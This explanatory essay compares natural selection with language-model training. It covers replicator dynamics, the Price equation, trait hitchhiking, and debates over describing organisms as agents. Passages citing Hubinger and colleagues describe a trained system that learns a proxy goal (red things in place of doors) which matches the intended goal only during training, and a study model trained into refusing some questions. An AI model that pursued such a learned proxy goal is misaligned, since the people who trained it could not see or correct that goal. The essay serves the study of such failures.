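# Fitness maximization in evolutionary biology and what it teaches about trained AI models

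## Natural selection and model training: shared terms and shared arithmetic

Fitness maximization is the idea, common in evolutionary biology, that living things behave as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Biologists who study feeding, mating or parental care routinely rely on it. For example, they calculate how many eggs a bird should lay to produce the most surviving young, then compare that number with real nests. They don't assume that the bird does the calculation. Biologists and philosophers still disagree about when natural selection justifies describing organisms this way, and about what exactly an organism would be maximizing.

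AI researchers have run into a similar question about their own systems. Engineers build a language model (a program that produces text, like those behind chatbots) by running a training process that repeatedly adjusts the model according to a score, rather than by writing out its behavior line by line. The question is whether the finished model maximizes that score, something that correlated with the score during training, or nothing at all.

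### The vocabulary of selection

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops or functions, and an allele is a variant of a gene. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries, and its phenotype is its observable traits, including behavior. The phenotype depends on the environment as well as the genotype, so *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) models a genotype as a map from environmental cues to phenotypes. For example, a bacterium's genes might determine how thick a membrane it grows at each temperature.

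Natural selection requires heritable variation, which means that individuals differ and offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that vary. Variants whose bearers leave more offspring then become more common. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. Fitness is a measure of how much an individual or a type contributes to the next generation. Biologists have several such measures, which can disagree, but counting offspring is enough in the simplest cases.

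### Three types, one generation

A hypothetical population of microbes reproduces by copying, without sex or mutation. It has 100 individuals of each of three types, A, B and C. Each A leaves one descendant in the next generation, each B leaves two and each C three, so their fitnesses are 1, 2 and 3. The next generation has 100 As, 200 Bs and 300 Cs, and the types' shares have changed from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Mean fitness, the average over all individuals, has risen from 2 to (1/6 × 1) + (1/3 × 2) + (1/2 × 3), or 2.33.

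In each round, a type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by mean fitness. This rule, which produces the numbers above, is the generation-by-generation form of the replicator equation. B kept its share in the first round because its fitness equaled the mean. In the second round the mean is 2.33, so B drops from 1/3 to 2/7 although its fitness hasn't changed. After ten rounds C has 98% of the population. (The first rise in mean fitness, one third, equals the variance in fitness divided by its mean, a result closely related to a famous and much disputed theorem of R. A. Fisher's.) Only the number of each type changed during these rounds, and no A turned into a C.

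When generations blur into continuous time, the same rule becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − m)

where xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ its fitness and m the mean fitness. Types above the mean grow, types below it shrink, and the speed depends on the gap.

Rappeport and Nitzan point out that the generation-by-generation form is identical to Bayes' rule for revising beliefs, with competing hypotheses in place of types and the likelihood of the evidence in place of fitness. Results from one field can therefore be used in the other. But a population of microbes and a scientist weighing hypotheses have little else in common, so a shared equation does not show that two processes are alike in other ways.

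### The vocabulary of training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. Large language models have billions of them. A loss is a number measuring how badly the network did, and a reward is one measuring how well it did. In the first stage of a language model's training, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. The training objective is whichever of these measures the process uses. A gradient update calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss or raise the reward, then changes all the parameters at once.

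Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions and adjusting it according to those rewards. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a reply. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In the basic case described in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the update looks much like selection. It raises the probability of the sampled tokens (words or pieces of words) when a reply has a positive "advantage", meaning that it did better than the comparison, and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

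### The same equation in a learning machine

In one simple case the resemblance is exact. Imagine a machine with three levers that always pay 1, 2 and 3. The learner keeps an adjustable number yᵢ, called a logit, for each lever, and pulls lever i with probability

pᵢ = e^yᵢ / (e^y₁ + e^y₂ + e^y₃)

This is a softmax policy. Natural policy gradient is a training method that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities move, instead of by how much the logits move. With fixed rewards it reduces to something very plain: each logit rises at a rate equal to its lever's reward. (Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only differences count.) It follows from the softmax formula that the logarithm of pᵢ grows at the rate rᵢ − R, where rᵢ is the lever's reward and R is the policy's average reward. Hence

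dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − R)

which is the replicator equation with probabilities for shares and reward for fitness. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, built a learning algorithm for games on this link, and Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give the derivation for fixed rewards.

When time runs in separate steps instead of continuously, fitnesses multiply while rewards add up in the exponent, so a reward of r has the same effect as a fitness of e^r. Levers with rewards equal to the logarithms of 1, 2 and 3 would move the learner from equal probabilities to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 in a single step of size one, just like the microbes.

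### Where ordinary training departs from it

Most training does not use the natural gradient. Under the ordinary gradient, each logit moves at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − R), and the extra factor of pᵢ makes the learner slow to adopt actions it rarely takes. Suppose it pulls levers A and B 49.5% of the time each and C, the best lever, 1% of the time. Under the replicator equation, C's probability grows at a proportional rate of 1.485, three times B's rate of 0.485. Under the ordinary gradient, C's rate is about 0.022 and B's is about 0.247, so B, the second-best lever, becomes even more likely relative to C, at least for a while.

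Hennes and colleagues show the harm this can do in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. The learner took that player's role against an opponent who showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. By the switch, the ordinary learner had made tails so improbable that it recovered slowly. When a third option that always forfeits the round was added, the ordinary learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a learner using the discrete replicator rule stayed constant.

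Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, if the rewards stay fixed, the ordinary gradient eventually drives the probability of every inferior option to zero, as the replicator equation does. They also found that when two options tie for best, the replicator equation preserves the ratio between them, whereas the ordinary gradient widens any lead one had at the start. A trained system's initial tendencies therefore affect the outcome more than the microbes' initial shares do.

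The lever machine also has a separate logit for each action. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes one reply more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, and it can produce replies the model almost never gave before. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that when language models are trained on reasoning problems, reinforcement learning both selects among strategies the model had already learned and improves those strategies, though improvement sometimes contributes less than selection.

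Gradient training also differs from natural selection in that it usually adjusts a single set of parameters rather than a population. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes both with one formula by letting a population cluster ever more tightly around its average. The statistical relation between traits and fitness then becomes a gradient, and a measure of curvature takes the role of variation among individuals. Frank notes that the formula is a way of partitioning change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot by itself show that a finding about organisms will hold for networks. Some researchers do train with populations. The method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) adds random noise to many copies of a language model's parameters and scores each copy by its reward.

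Still, something close to selection can happen inside a single network. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer quiz questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B; "Bob" did the reverse. The team then applied reinforcement learning to A-labeled questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B. Because the team built the model to be a mixture, the result shows that training can select among whole patterns of behavior, but not how often this happens in models that weren't prepared this way.

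One piece of evolutionary bookkeeping covers all of these cases, the natural gradient and the ordinary one alike. The Price equation, published in 1970, splits the change in the average level of any trait into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E(w Δs)

Here s is an individual's trait value and w is its relative fitness (fitness divided by the mean). The covariance measures how much the trait and relative fitness vary together. The other term is the average change in the trait between parent and offspring, weighted by relative fitness. Suppose the C microbes happen to be blue. The blue share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the covariance is exactly 1/6 whether or not being blue contributes to their fitness.

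Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the equation for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Their population consists of prompt–reply pairs, and w is the ratio of a pair's probability after an update to its probability before. They trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correctness, and tracked how much wrong suggestions swayed it. The covariance closely matched the measured change in this unrewarded trait. Their biological parallel, the long tail of the male widowbird, fits less well, because males with artificially lengthened tails won more mates, which suggests that the tail causes success rather than merely accompanying it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

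### What corresponds to what

Writers who compare evolution with training usually pair the terms as follows.

| Evolution | Training | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training process | In part: the match is exact only in simple cases |
| Genome | Parameters | Yes |
| Phenotype | Outputs | Less so |
| Organism | Trained model | Yes |
| Fitness | Reward, or loss with the sign reversed | Yes |

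Some critics would pair the genome with the code that sets up training, and the parameters with what an animal learns in its lifetime. Researchers have also chosen different counterparts for the organism, and so different populations under selection. Soubki and colleagues use prompt–reply pairs. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses the deployed copies of a model, which people keep or discard. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, adopts the proposal that the units are computations inside the model, which gain or lose influence over its actions. The pairing of fitness with reward is also loose, because a designer specifies a reward in advance, whereas relative fitness in the Price equation is a record of what did increase. The counterpart of relative fitness in training is the change in probability.

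Evolutionary biology also borrows from machine learning. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) uses the theory of overfitting, in which a learner memorizes its examples and does badly on new ones, to explain why some lineages get stuck with adaptations to past environments.

### Three claims about maximizing

People who call an organism a fitness maximizer, or a model a reward maximizer, may mean any of three things.

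They may mean that the process favors what scores well. This is a claim about selection or training, not about what goes on inside a C, and in the microbe example it is true by arithmetic. It also allows for passenger traits such as the blue color, and it concerns only the variants that turned up. A type D with fitness 4 would have beaten C if it had existed.

They may mean that the product behaves as if it were maximizing the score. This is a stronger claim, because the product must choose its highest-scoring option in every situation the speaker has in mind. The model that became Alice did well on A-labeled questions but then refused B-labeled ones, where the same answers would have scored just as well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "behavioral objective" for the goal that a system's behavior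 appears to serve. The paper adds that even a bottle cap has one, if we count the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so the description is informative only when it is simpler than a list of what the thing does.

Or they may mean that the product wants the score, in the sense that whatever internal process picks its actions takes the score into account. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. On their account, plants carry out routines that selection has already filtered, while humans plan, but seldom with the aim of making their alleles more frequent. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, but their distinction does not depend on it. *Physics of RL* makes a similar distinction within language models, between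 reasoning that seeks reward and behavior that earns high reward without any thought of it.

We cannot tell from good training performance which goal a system has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A system that seeks red things will collect exactly the same reward as one that seeks doors or one that seeks the reward itself, until it is placed in a maze with a blue door.

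## Describing organisms as agents with goals

Biologists write about egg-laying birds as if the birds were trying to leave descendants, and they write the same way about organisms that have no brain. For example, we can describe a cactus as an agent that is trying to survive and reproduce, and the spines that keep plant-eating animals away as its strategy for doing so. This example comes from *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a 2018 book by the philosopher Samir Okasha about agential thinking, the practice of describing an evolved entity, or selection itself, as if it were an agent with goals and strategies. The practice is widespread in evolutionary biology, and Robert Wilson's review of the book notes that biologists apply it to mindless organisms as well as rational ones.

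### The organism as agent and selection as agent

Okasha distinguishes two types of agential thinking. In type 1, the agent is something that evolution has produced, usually an organism but sometimes a gene or a group, as when someone says that a cactus uses its spines to protect itself. In type 2, the agent is natural selection itself, often called "Mother Nature", as when someone says that nature gave the cactus spines to protect it.

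Okasha defends type 1, with conditions, and would drop type 2. According to Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021), Okasha worries that type 2 encourages the common but mistaken belief that evolution is heading toward ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. Biologists are divided over the mathematical question of whether selection maximizes anything. Birch notes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that the idea has a bad reputation in population genetics, but that many researchers in other fields still think organisms behave as if maximizing their fitness.

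Another problem with type 2 concerns the beliefs it attributes to Mother Nature. A person's beliefs help to explain what she does, including mistakes such as taking the wrong umbrella because she thought it was hers. Von Bülow (2014) objects in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs don't explain her actions in this way, because she simply does whatever she "desires" to do.

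Distinguishing the types also matters for type 1. If selection isn't an agent with a goal, the fact that it produced an organism isn't enough to show that the organism is well adapted. Okasha concludes that we need evidence about organisms themselves to justify treating them as adapted.

### Three facts about organisms

Okasha points to three biological facts that can justify type 1 talk. The first is goal-directed behavior, which reaches the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances, as when a salmon finds its way back to the stream where it hatched. The second is behavioral flexibility, or doing different things in different circumstances. Scrub jays, for example, put off hiding their food while other birds are watching. The third is having adaptations. A cactus shows little of the first two, but its spines are clearly an adaptation.

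These facts can suggest different goals. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day in response to light. The movement keeps their light level constant, so we might say that is its goal. But the behavior probably spread because of something correlated with light level, such as safety from predators. The plankton's ordinary behavior therefore fits more than one goal, like that of the maze-runner that may be seeking doors or red things.

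It can also be unclear what a biologist means to explain by attributing a goal to an organism. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say they do this because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha accepts this as an ultimate explanation, which is about why the behavior evolved. He thinks it is false as a proximate explanation, which is about what happens inside the bee when it eats an egg. The bee's nervous system is too simple and its behavior too rigid for it to have desires about the queen.

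Even behavior that looks like planning can come from a simple rule. When hunting, *Portia* spiders seem to scan the terrain before taking long detours around obstacles, and they lose sight of their prey on the way. Experiments showed that they choose which way to move based on whether they see horizontal lines. Explaining the detour by the spider's beliefs and desires would get the mechanism wrong, even if the detour did evolve because it helps the spider catch prey.

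### Unity of purpose

Biologists can say that spines have the function of protecting the cactus without saying that the cactus has a goal. Okasha argues that a goal, unlike a function, belongs to the whole organism rather than to a single trait. Ascribing a goal to an organism therefore assumes that it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its different traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, enhancing its fitness.

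The assumption that everything an animal does is good for that animal fails for an ant infected with a liver fluke. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening the infected ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps on with its jaws, which makes a sheep more likely to swallow it. Although the ant's foraging serves its own reproduction, its climbing serves the fluke's. A biologist who made the assumption would look for a way that climbing benefits the ant, and there isn't one.

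One of the organism's own genes can also cause the trouble. Okasha imagines a mouse gene that makes a mother kill any pup without a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, but we couldn't explain its spread by what the mother was trying to achieve, because the killing leaves her with fewer offspring. Many species have real genes that spread even though they harm the organism carrying them. Still, Okasha argues that most organisms suppress such conflicts well enough that we can usually treat the organisms as agents.

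Wilson objects to that "well enough". Okasha doesn't require complete unity of purpose, which would disqualify almost every organism, since few are wholly free of internal conflict. But if unity comes in degrees, Wilson argues, it is hard to see how we could use it to decide when to stop treating the organism as the agent and treat its genes as agents instead.

One example is a flowering plant that produces no pollen because of genes in its mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of its cells. Okasha says that this male sterility is a goal of those genes and not of the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say instead that the plant tolerates it. People also have conflicting motives, and we still treat them as agents unless the conflict is extreme.

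Wilson seems right that unity of purpose provides no threshold, but we can still use it to assess one trait at a time. Male sterility spread because plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed and not the pollen, so a mitochondrial gene loses nothing when pollen disappears and gains if the plant makes more seed. Describing the plant as an agent that tolerates sterility doesn't explain why it spread.

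Jonathan Birch's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* argues that unity of purpose is not enough to justify describing something as an agent. The parts of a watch all serve one purpose, but we don't understand a watch any better by thinking of it as an agent. Birch suggests that the description suits an organism that is both adapted and flexible, because such an organism faces something like a choice. A cactus, with its fixed spines, barely meets that standard. He thinks describing genes as agents would need a separate justification, since nothing a gene does resembles choosing.

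### What biologists gain from it

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019) argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* that much of this discussion misses the point. He says biologists use the concept of an agent mainly to make predictions, whereas Okasha asks how well it describes organisms. Every scientific model contains falsehoods, and these are acceptable if the predictions are good. Models of rabbit populations, for example, allow fractions of a rabbit.

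Gardner's case rests partly on human psychology. People are good at reasoning about agents, and problems that stump most of us become easy when recast in terms of agents with goals. A biologist who can ask what an animal would want is therefore more likely to notice an interesting pattern than one who must think only about genotype frequencies.

Biologists also use the idea of an agent in their models. They often predict a trait by working out its best possible value, and "best" has no meaning until they specify the agent and its goal. For example, female rats kill their malformed pups. If we treat the mother as an agent who has limited milk and wants as many surviving young as possible, we would expect her to kill weak pups more readily when food is short. An experiment could check whether she does.

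Gardner stresses that biologists can reason this way without believing that the trait has reached its optimum, or even that it is an adaptation. They do have to choose which agent to describe, and the choice matters when what is best for an individual is not best for its group. When the same thing is best for both, they can choose either. For example, a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can be described as an agent in its own right or as part of the body's response to infection, and Gardner considers both descriptions valid.

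### Darwinian paranoia

Gardner gives no evidence for his claim about human reasoning, but the best-known critic of agential thinking, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, agrees that we think more acutely about agents than about abstract causes. Godfrey-Smith, whose 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* supplied the word "agential", doubts that this is a good thing. He thinks we find agendas so satisfying as explanations that, once we have found one, we are reluctant to accept a less satisfying explanation. He calls the result "Darwinian paranoia", the biologist Richard Francis's term for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome.

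Someone in this state may replace one proposed agenda with another but won't consider that there may be none. They would keep looking for a purpose in the blue color of the C microbes, which spread only because it happened to accompany a high rate of reproduction.

Veit cites a 1944 experiment that shows how little it takes for us to see things as agents. The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a larger shape with a kind of door. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions and goals.

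Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who has done most to defend such talk, rejects the criticism. Dennett (2011), reviewing Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, calls the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" a "brilliant propaganda stroke". He points out that agential talk is found everywhere from molecular genetics to research on the origin of life. Godfrey-Smith himself writes about the alignment of reproductive interests. Dennett doesn't mind that the talk is partly literal and partly metaphorical, because he sees no sharp line between real agents and things that merely act like them, and thinks a Darwinian should not expect one. Above all, he had expected the book to supply "a parade of Bad Examples" in which agential thinking led biologists astray, and he found none.

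The two were partly arguing about different things. Godfrey-Smith objects only to picturing evolution itself as a contest between agents, not to explaining traits as adaptations or calculating optima. But the demand for examples was fair, and Veit has tried to provide them.

His main example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. When it grows in a beaker of broth, mutants that produce glue soon appear. Their cells stick together and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Then other mutants appear that live in the mat without making glue. Biologists call them cheats, and as the cheats multiply, the mat collapses.

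The word "cheat" makes cheats sound like a problem that any group must solve to evolve into something like a multicellular organism. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed in 2010 that cheats might instead be part of the solution, because they can leave a doomed mat and found new ones. In a later experiment by Katrin Hammerschmidt, Rainey and others, groups whose life cycle included cheats reached higher fitness than groups under a regime that purged them. Veit argues that Rainey and Kerr's idea looks almost obvious in hindsight, and that the word "cheat" made it hard to see. He reports that the biologist Corina Tarnita advised using "producers" and "non-producers" instead.

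This is weaker evidence than Veit needs. Rainey and Kerr had their idea while using the word "cheats", which they put in their paper's title. And Veit concedes that it is hard to tell whether the mistake was treating the cells as agents at all or only giving them the wrong role. The example does support Tarnita's advice for cases where nobody yet knows an organism's role.

The other danger Veit describes is a return to essentialism, the old habit of sorting living things by fixed underlying natures. An agent has to last long enough to pursue its goal, so people who think about evolution in terms of agents tend to look for something that persists beneath the change. Genes seem to fit because they survive as copies. Godfrey-Smith replies that evolution doesn't need anything that persists, since it can happen in a population where every individual is new and slightly different from its parents.

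### When the rational choice is not what evolves

Agential thinking can also fail for simple arithmetical reasons. In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober examined a rule of thumb he called the heuristic of personification, according to which selection will favor a trait over its alternatives if and only if a rational agent who wanted to maximize fitness would choose it. Sober's counterexample is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that, in the original story, each of two prisoners is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent.

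For a biological version, suppose that animals meet in pairs and that each would have 2 offspring if left alone. An animal that cooperates gives up 1 offspring and provides its partner with 3 more. One that defects does nothing. The table shows how many offspring an animal has in each case.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Animal cooperates | 4 | 1 |
| Animal defects | 5 | 2 |

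Defecting yields one more offspring in either column. A rational agent who wants offspring and cannot influence her partner will therefore defect.

If the animals pair up at random, selection favors defection, the same choice she makes. Cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, so defectors always average one more offspring, and cooperation dies out. But suppose that animals tend to meet their own type, perhaps because the young settle near their parents. If half the population are cooperators and each animal has an 80% chance of meeting its own type, cooperators average (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × 1) = 3.4 offspring, and defectors average (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × 2) = 2.6. The cooperators' share then rises from 50% to about 57% in one generation.

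Any given cooperator would still have had one more offspring by defecting against the same partner. The rational agent compares her own options with the partner held fixed, while selection compares the averages of two types, and those averages depend on the company each type keeps. If b is the benefit to the partner and c the cost to the cooperator, cooperation spreads whenever

P(C|C) − P(C|D) > c/b

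where P(C|C) is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator and P(C|D) is a defector's chance of meeting one. In the example the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 1/3.

Sober recognized that his conclusion depends on what we count as rational. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should treat her own choice as evidence about what others have done. Such an agent would reason that if she cooperates, her partner has an 80% chance of cooperating too. She would get the same averages, 3.4 and 2.6, and cooperate. The heuristic also works if we change what the agent wants. If she values her partner's offspring at 0.6 of her own, cooperating is worth (0.6 × 3) − 1, or 0.8, whatever her partner does.

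Both repairs work here only because we already know how the animals pair up. Without that information, we can't tell which rational agent to imagine.

Risk can cause a similar failure, in a case that Birch takes from the economist Arthur Robson. Lottery A gives an animal 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and lottery B gives it 1 or 8. An animal that wanted offspring would choose A. But suppose that one coin toss decides the outcome for all the A-choosers in a generation, as a drought might, while each B-chooser gets a separate toss. In a large population, the B-choosers average 4.5 offspring in every generation. Over two generations, one good and one bad for the A-choosers, the B-choosers multiply about 20-fold and the A-choosers only 9-fold, so selection favors B in the long run.

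### Before calling something an agent

To help avoid these failures, someone describing an organism as an agent can specify which entity is the agent and what its goal is, and check whether parasites or genes may have shaped the trait in ways that help them spread. For example, "the infected ant wants to climb" is misleading because the climbing helps the parasite spread.

Anyone who describes an animal as having a goal should also be clear about whether the goal explains why the behavior evolved or how the animal produces it. The second kind of claim needs experiments on the animal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed such an experiment for rats that have learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive to the rat and then offers the lever again. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit, but if it stops, its behavior depends on whether it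 still wants the food.

Finally, it helps to work out the prediction again without the agent, by asking whether the descendants of a mutant with the trait would become more common in this population, given which partners they would meet and which risks they would share. Godfrey-Smith regards this way of thinking as free of paranoia. When its prediction differs from the one based on a rational agent, as it does for the cooperators above, the agent description has to be dropped.

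## Whether natural selection raises average fitness

Natural selection raised average fitness among the microbes A, B and C, but in many models of sexual populations average fitness falls, even when only selection is changing how common each allele is. The reason to expect a rise doesn't depend on describing organisms as agents. A mutation spreads when its bearers leave more offspring than other individuals do, so the average number of offspring ought to rise as it spreads.

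### The adaptive landscape

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a hilly landscape. Each point is a possible state of a population, such as a particular set of allele frequencies, and the height is the population's mean fitness in that state. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak. The population is then stuck there, even if a higher peak lies across a valley.

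In this picture, Birch separates the claim that populations come to rest only at peaks from the claim that a population not yet at rest moves uphill. Either could be true without the other. For example, a population might climb reliably and still stop halfway up a slope.

Both claims are about the average fitness of a population, but an ecologist who predicts how many eggs a bird will lay usually makes an assumption about individual birds. Birch therefore distinguishes four principles.

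| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably pushes the population toward higher mean fitness |
| Fitness of individuals | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that gives it the highest fitness available | MAX-D: selection reliably pushes the population toward that state |

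Birch (2017) argues in *Fitness Maximization* that none of the four claims entails any of the others. Sickle-cell anemia shows that MAX-A can hold when MAX-C fails. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects a person against malaria, but two copies cause the disease. In the standard model, evolution stops at a mixture of alleles that gives the highest mean fitness possible under random mating, yet people with no copies or two copies don't have the fittest phenotype. MAX-C can also hold when MAX-A fails, as when defectors take over in the prisoner's dilemma. Each animal is doing the best it can given what the others do, but they would all have more offspring if they all cooperated.

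### Deriving the Price equation

The Price equation, which the first section used to track traits in microbes and language models, takes only a few lines to derive. Let qᵢ be the share of the population belonging to type i, and let sᵢ be that type's trait value. In the next generation, qᵢ′ is the share descended from type i and sᵢ′ is the average trait value of those descendants. The change in the average trait is then

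Σ qᵢ′sᵢ′ − Σ qᵢsᵢ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)sᵢ + Σ qᵢ′(sᵢ′ − sᵢ)

If wᵢ is relative fitness, then qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ, and the average of w is 1. Substituting this into the right-hand side gives

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E(w Δs)

The covariance is the selection term, and the rest is the transmission term, which covers every way in which offspring differ from their parents.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that economists use the same algebra to split the wage gap between two groups into one part due to different levels of education and another due to different pay for the same education. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, suggests that the Price equation is the most fundamental theorem of evolution because it is simple and several other well-known results follow from it.

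We get one of those results by letting the trait be fitness itself. Write W for an individual's number of offspring, so that w is W divided by the mean. If offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, the transmission term is zero and

change in mean fitness = Var(W) / mean fitness

For the microbes' first round, this gives 2/3 divided by 2, or 1/3, which matches the rise in their mean fitness. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall under these assumptions.

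Mean fitness can fall if offspring differ from their parents. Suppose C has taken over and one in ten of its descendants mutates into an A. Mean fitness drops from 3 to 2.8. The selection term is zero because there was no variation to select from, and the transmission term is −0.2. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives both equations for a model of AI systems and concludes that fitness is certain to increase only if mutation rates are very low.

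### Fisher's theorem and Moran's counterexample

In 1930, R. A. Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that a population's rate of increase in fitness equals its "genetic variance in fitness". He compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, and it seemed to establish MAX-B for living things in general. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, the theorem came to typify the idea that selection is a force that optimizes fitness.

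But in a sexual species, offspring are not copies of a parent. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin 1973) lists what P. A. P. Moran proved in his 1964 study of the standard model of two genes at different loci, or places on the chromosomes. Mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next, the population's equilibrium points generally don't coincide with the peaks or other flat points of mean fitness, and mean fitness depends on more than allele frequencies.

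A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how average fitness can fall. Suppose each member of a species carries one copy of each of two genes, one with alleles G and g and the other with alleles H and h. The combination GH has a fitness of 3, gh has a fitness of 2, and Gh and gH each have a fitness of 1. This is epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on which allele is present at another.

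At the start, half the population is GH and half is gh, so mean fitness is 2.5. GH individuals contribute 60% of the next generation's genes and gh individuals 40%. If individuals reproduced by copying themselves, mean fitness would rise to 2.6. Instead they mate at random, and each offspring receives each gene from either parent with equal probability, a reshuffling called recombination. Of the offspring, 48% have one GH parent and one gh parent, and half of those get a mismatched pair of genes. The new generation is 48% GH, 28% gh and 24% mismatched, and its mean fitness is 2.24.

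Selection did increase the frequency of the fitter alleles, G and H, from 50% to 60% each. Whether an allele spreads depends on how well its current bearers do with the other genes they have, but their offspring will have different combinations, which may be less fit.

The example also shows the problem with drawing Wright's map in terms of allele frequencies. With every allele at 50%, mean fitness is 2.5 if the population contains only GH and gh, but 1.75 if all four combinations are equally common, so the same point on the map would need two different heights.

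In this case mean fitness recovers as GH takes over, but recovery isn't guaranteed. Birch describes Moran's population as coming to rest far from any peak, and *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) discusses two-locus models that cycle, which can happen when selection and recombination are similarly strong. Mean fitness can also fall when only one gene is involved, if an individual's fitness depends on what others do.

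### Fisher's theorem as a partial change

Fisher's 1930 book opens with the words "Natural Selection is not Evolution." He knew that mean fitness could fall, and in 1941 he constructed an example. Frank reports that in the same year Fisher emphatically denied ever having written about the evolution of mean fitness.

The explanation came from George Price, who also devised the Price equation. *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (Price, 1972) argues that Fisher meant only the part of the change in fitness that selection produces, and that he often left out the words that would have made this clear. Price blames the confusion on "incomprehensibility rather than error". Warren Ewens drew population geneticists' attention to this reading in 1989.

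To see which part Fisher meant, we need his idea of an allele's average effect, which is roughly how much fitness would change, on average, if we replaced one copy of the alternative allele in an individual with a copy of this one. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, works through an example with a single gene that every individual carries in two copies.

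| Copies of the allele | Share of population | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 40% | 0.9 |

Mean fitness is 1.0. The best-fitting straight line through the three fitnesses, weighted by genotype frequency, rises by about 0.143 per copy of the allele. This slope is the average effect. The additive genetic variance is the variance in fitness that the line accounts for, here 0.0114.

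Selection raises the allele's frequency from 40% to 44%, which adds an average of 0.08 copies per individual. If each copy still adds 0.143 to fitness, mean fitness rises by 0.08 × 0.143, or 0.0114. This is the partial change, and it equals the additive genetic variance divided by mean fitness. Ewens and Lessard (2015), in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, state the theorem in this form for populations whose generations don't overlap.

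The actual change in mean fitness depends on who mates with whom. Grafen calculates that mean fitness rises by 0.0074 if the survivors mate at random and by 0.0220 if every individual fertilizes itself. The partial change is 0.0114 in both cases. In the example with G and H, the partial change is +0.10, but mean fitness falls by 0.26 because the breaking up of good combinations contributes −0.36.

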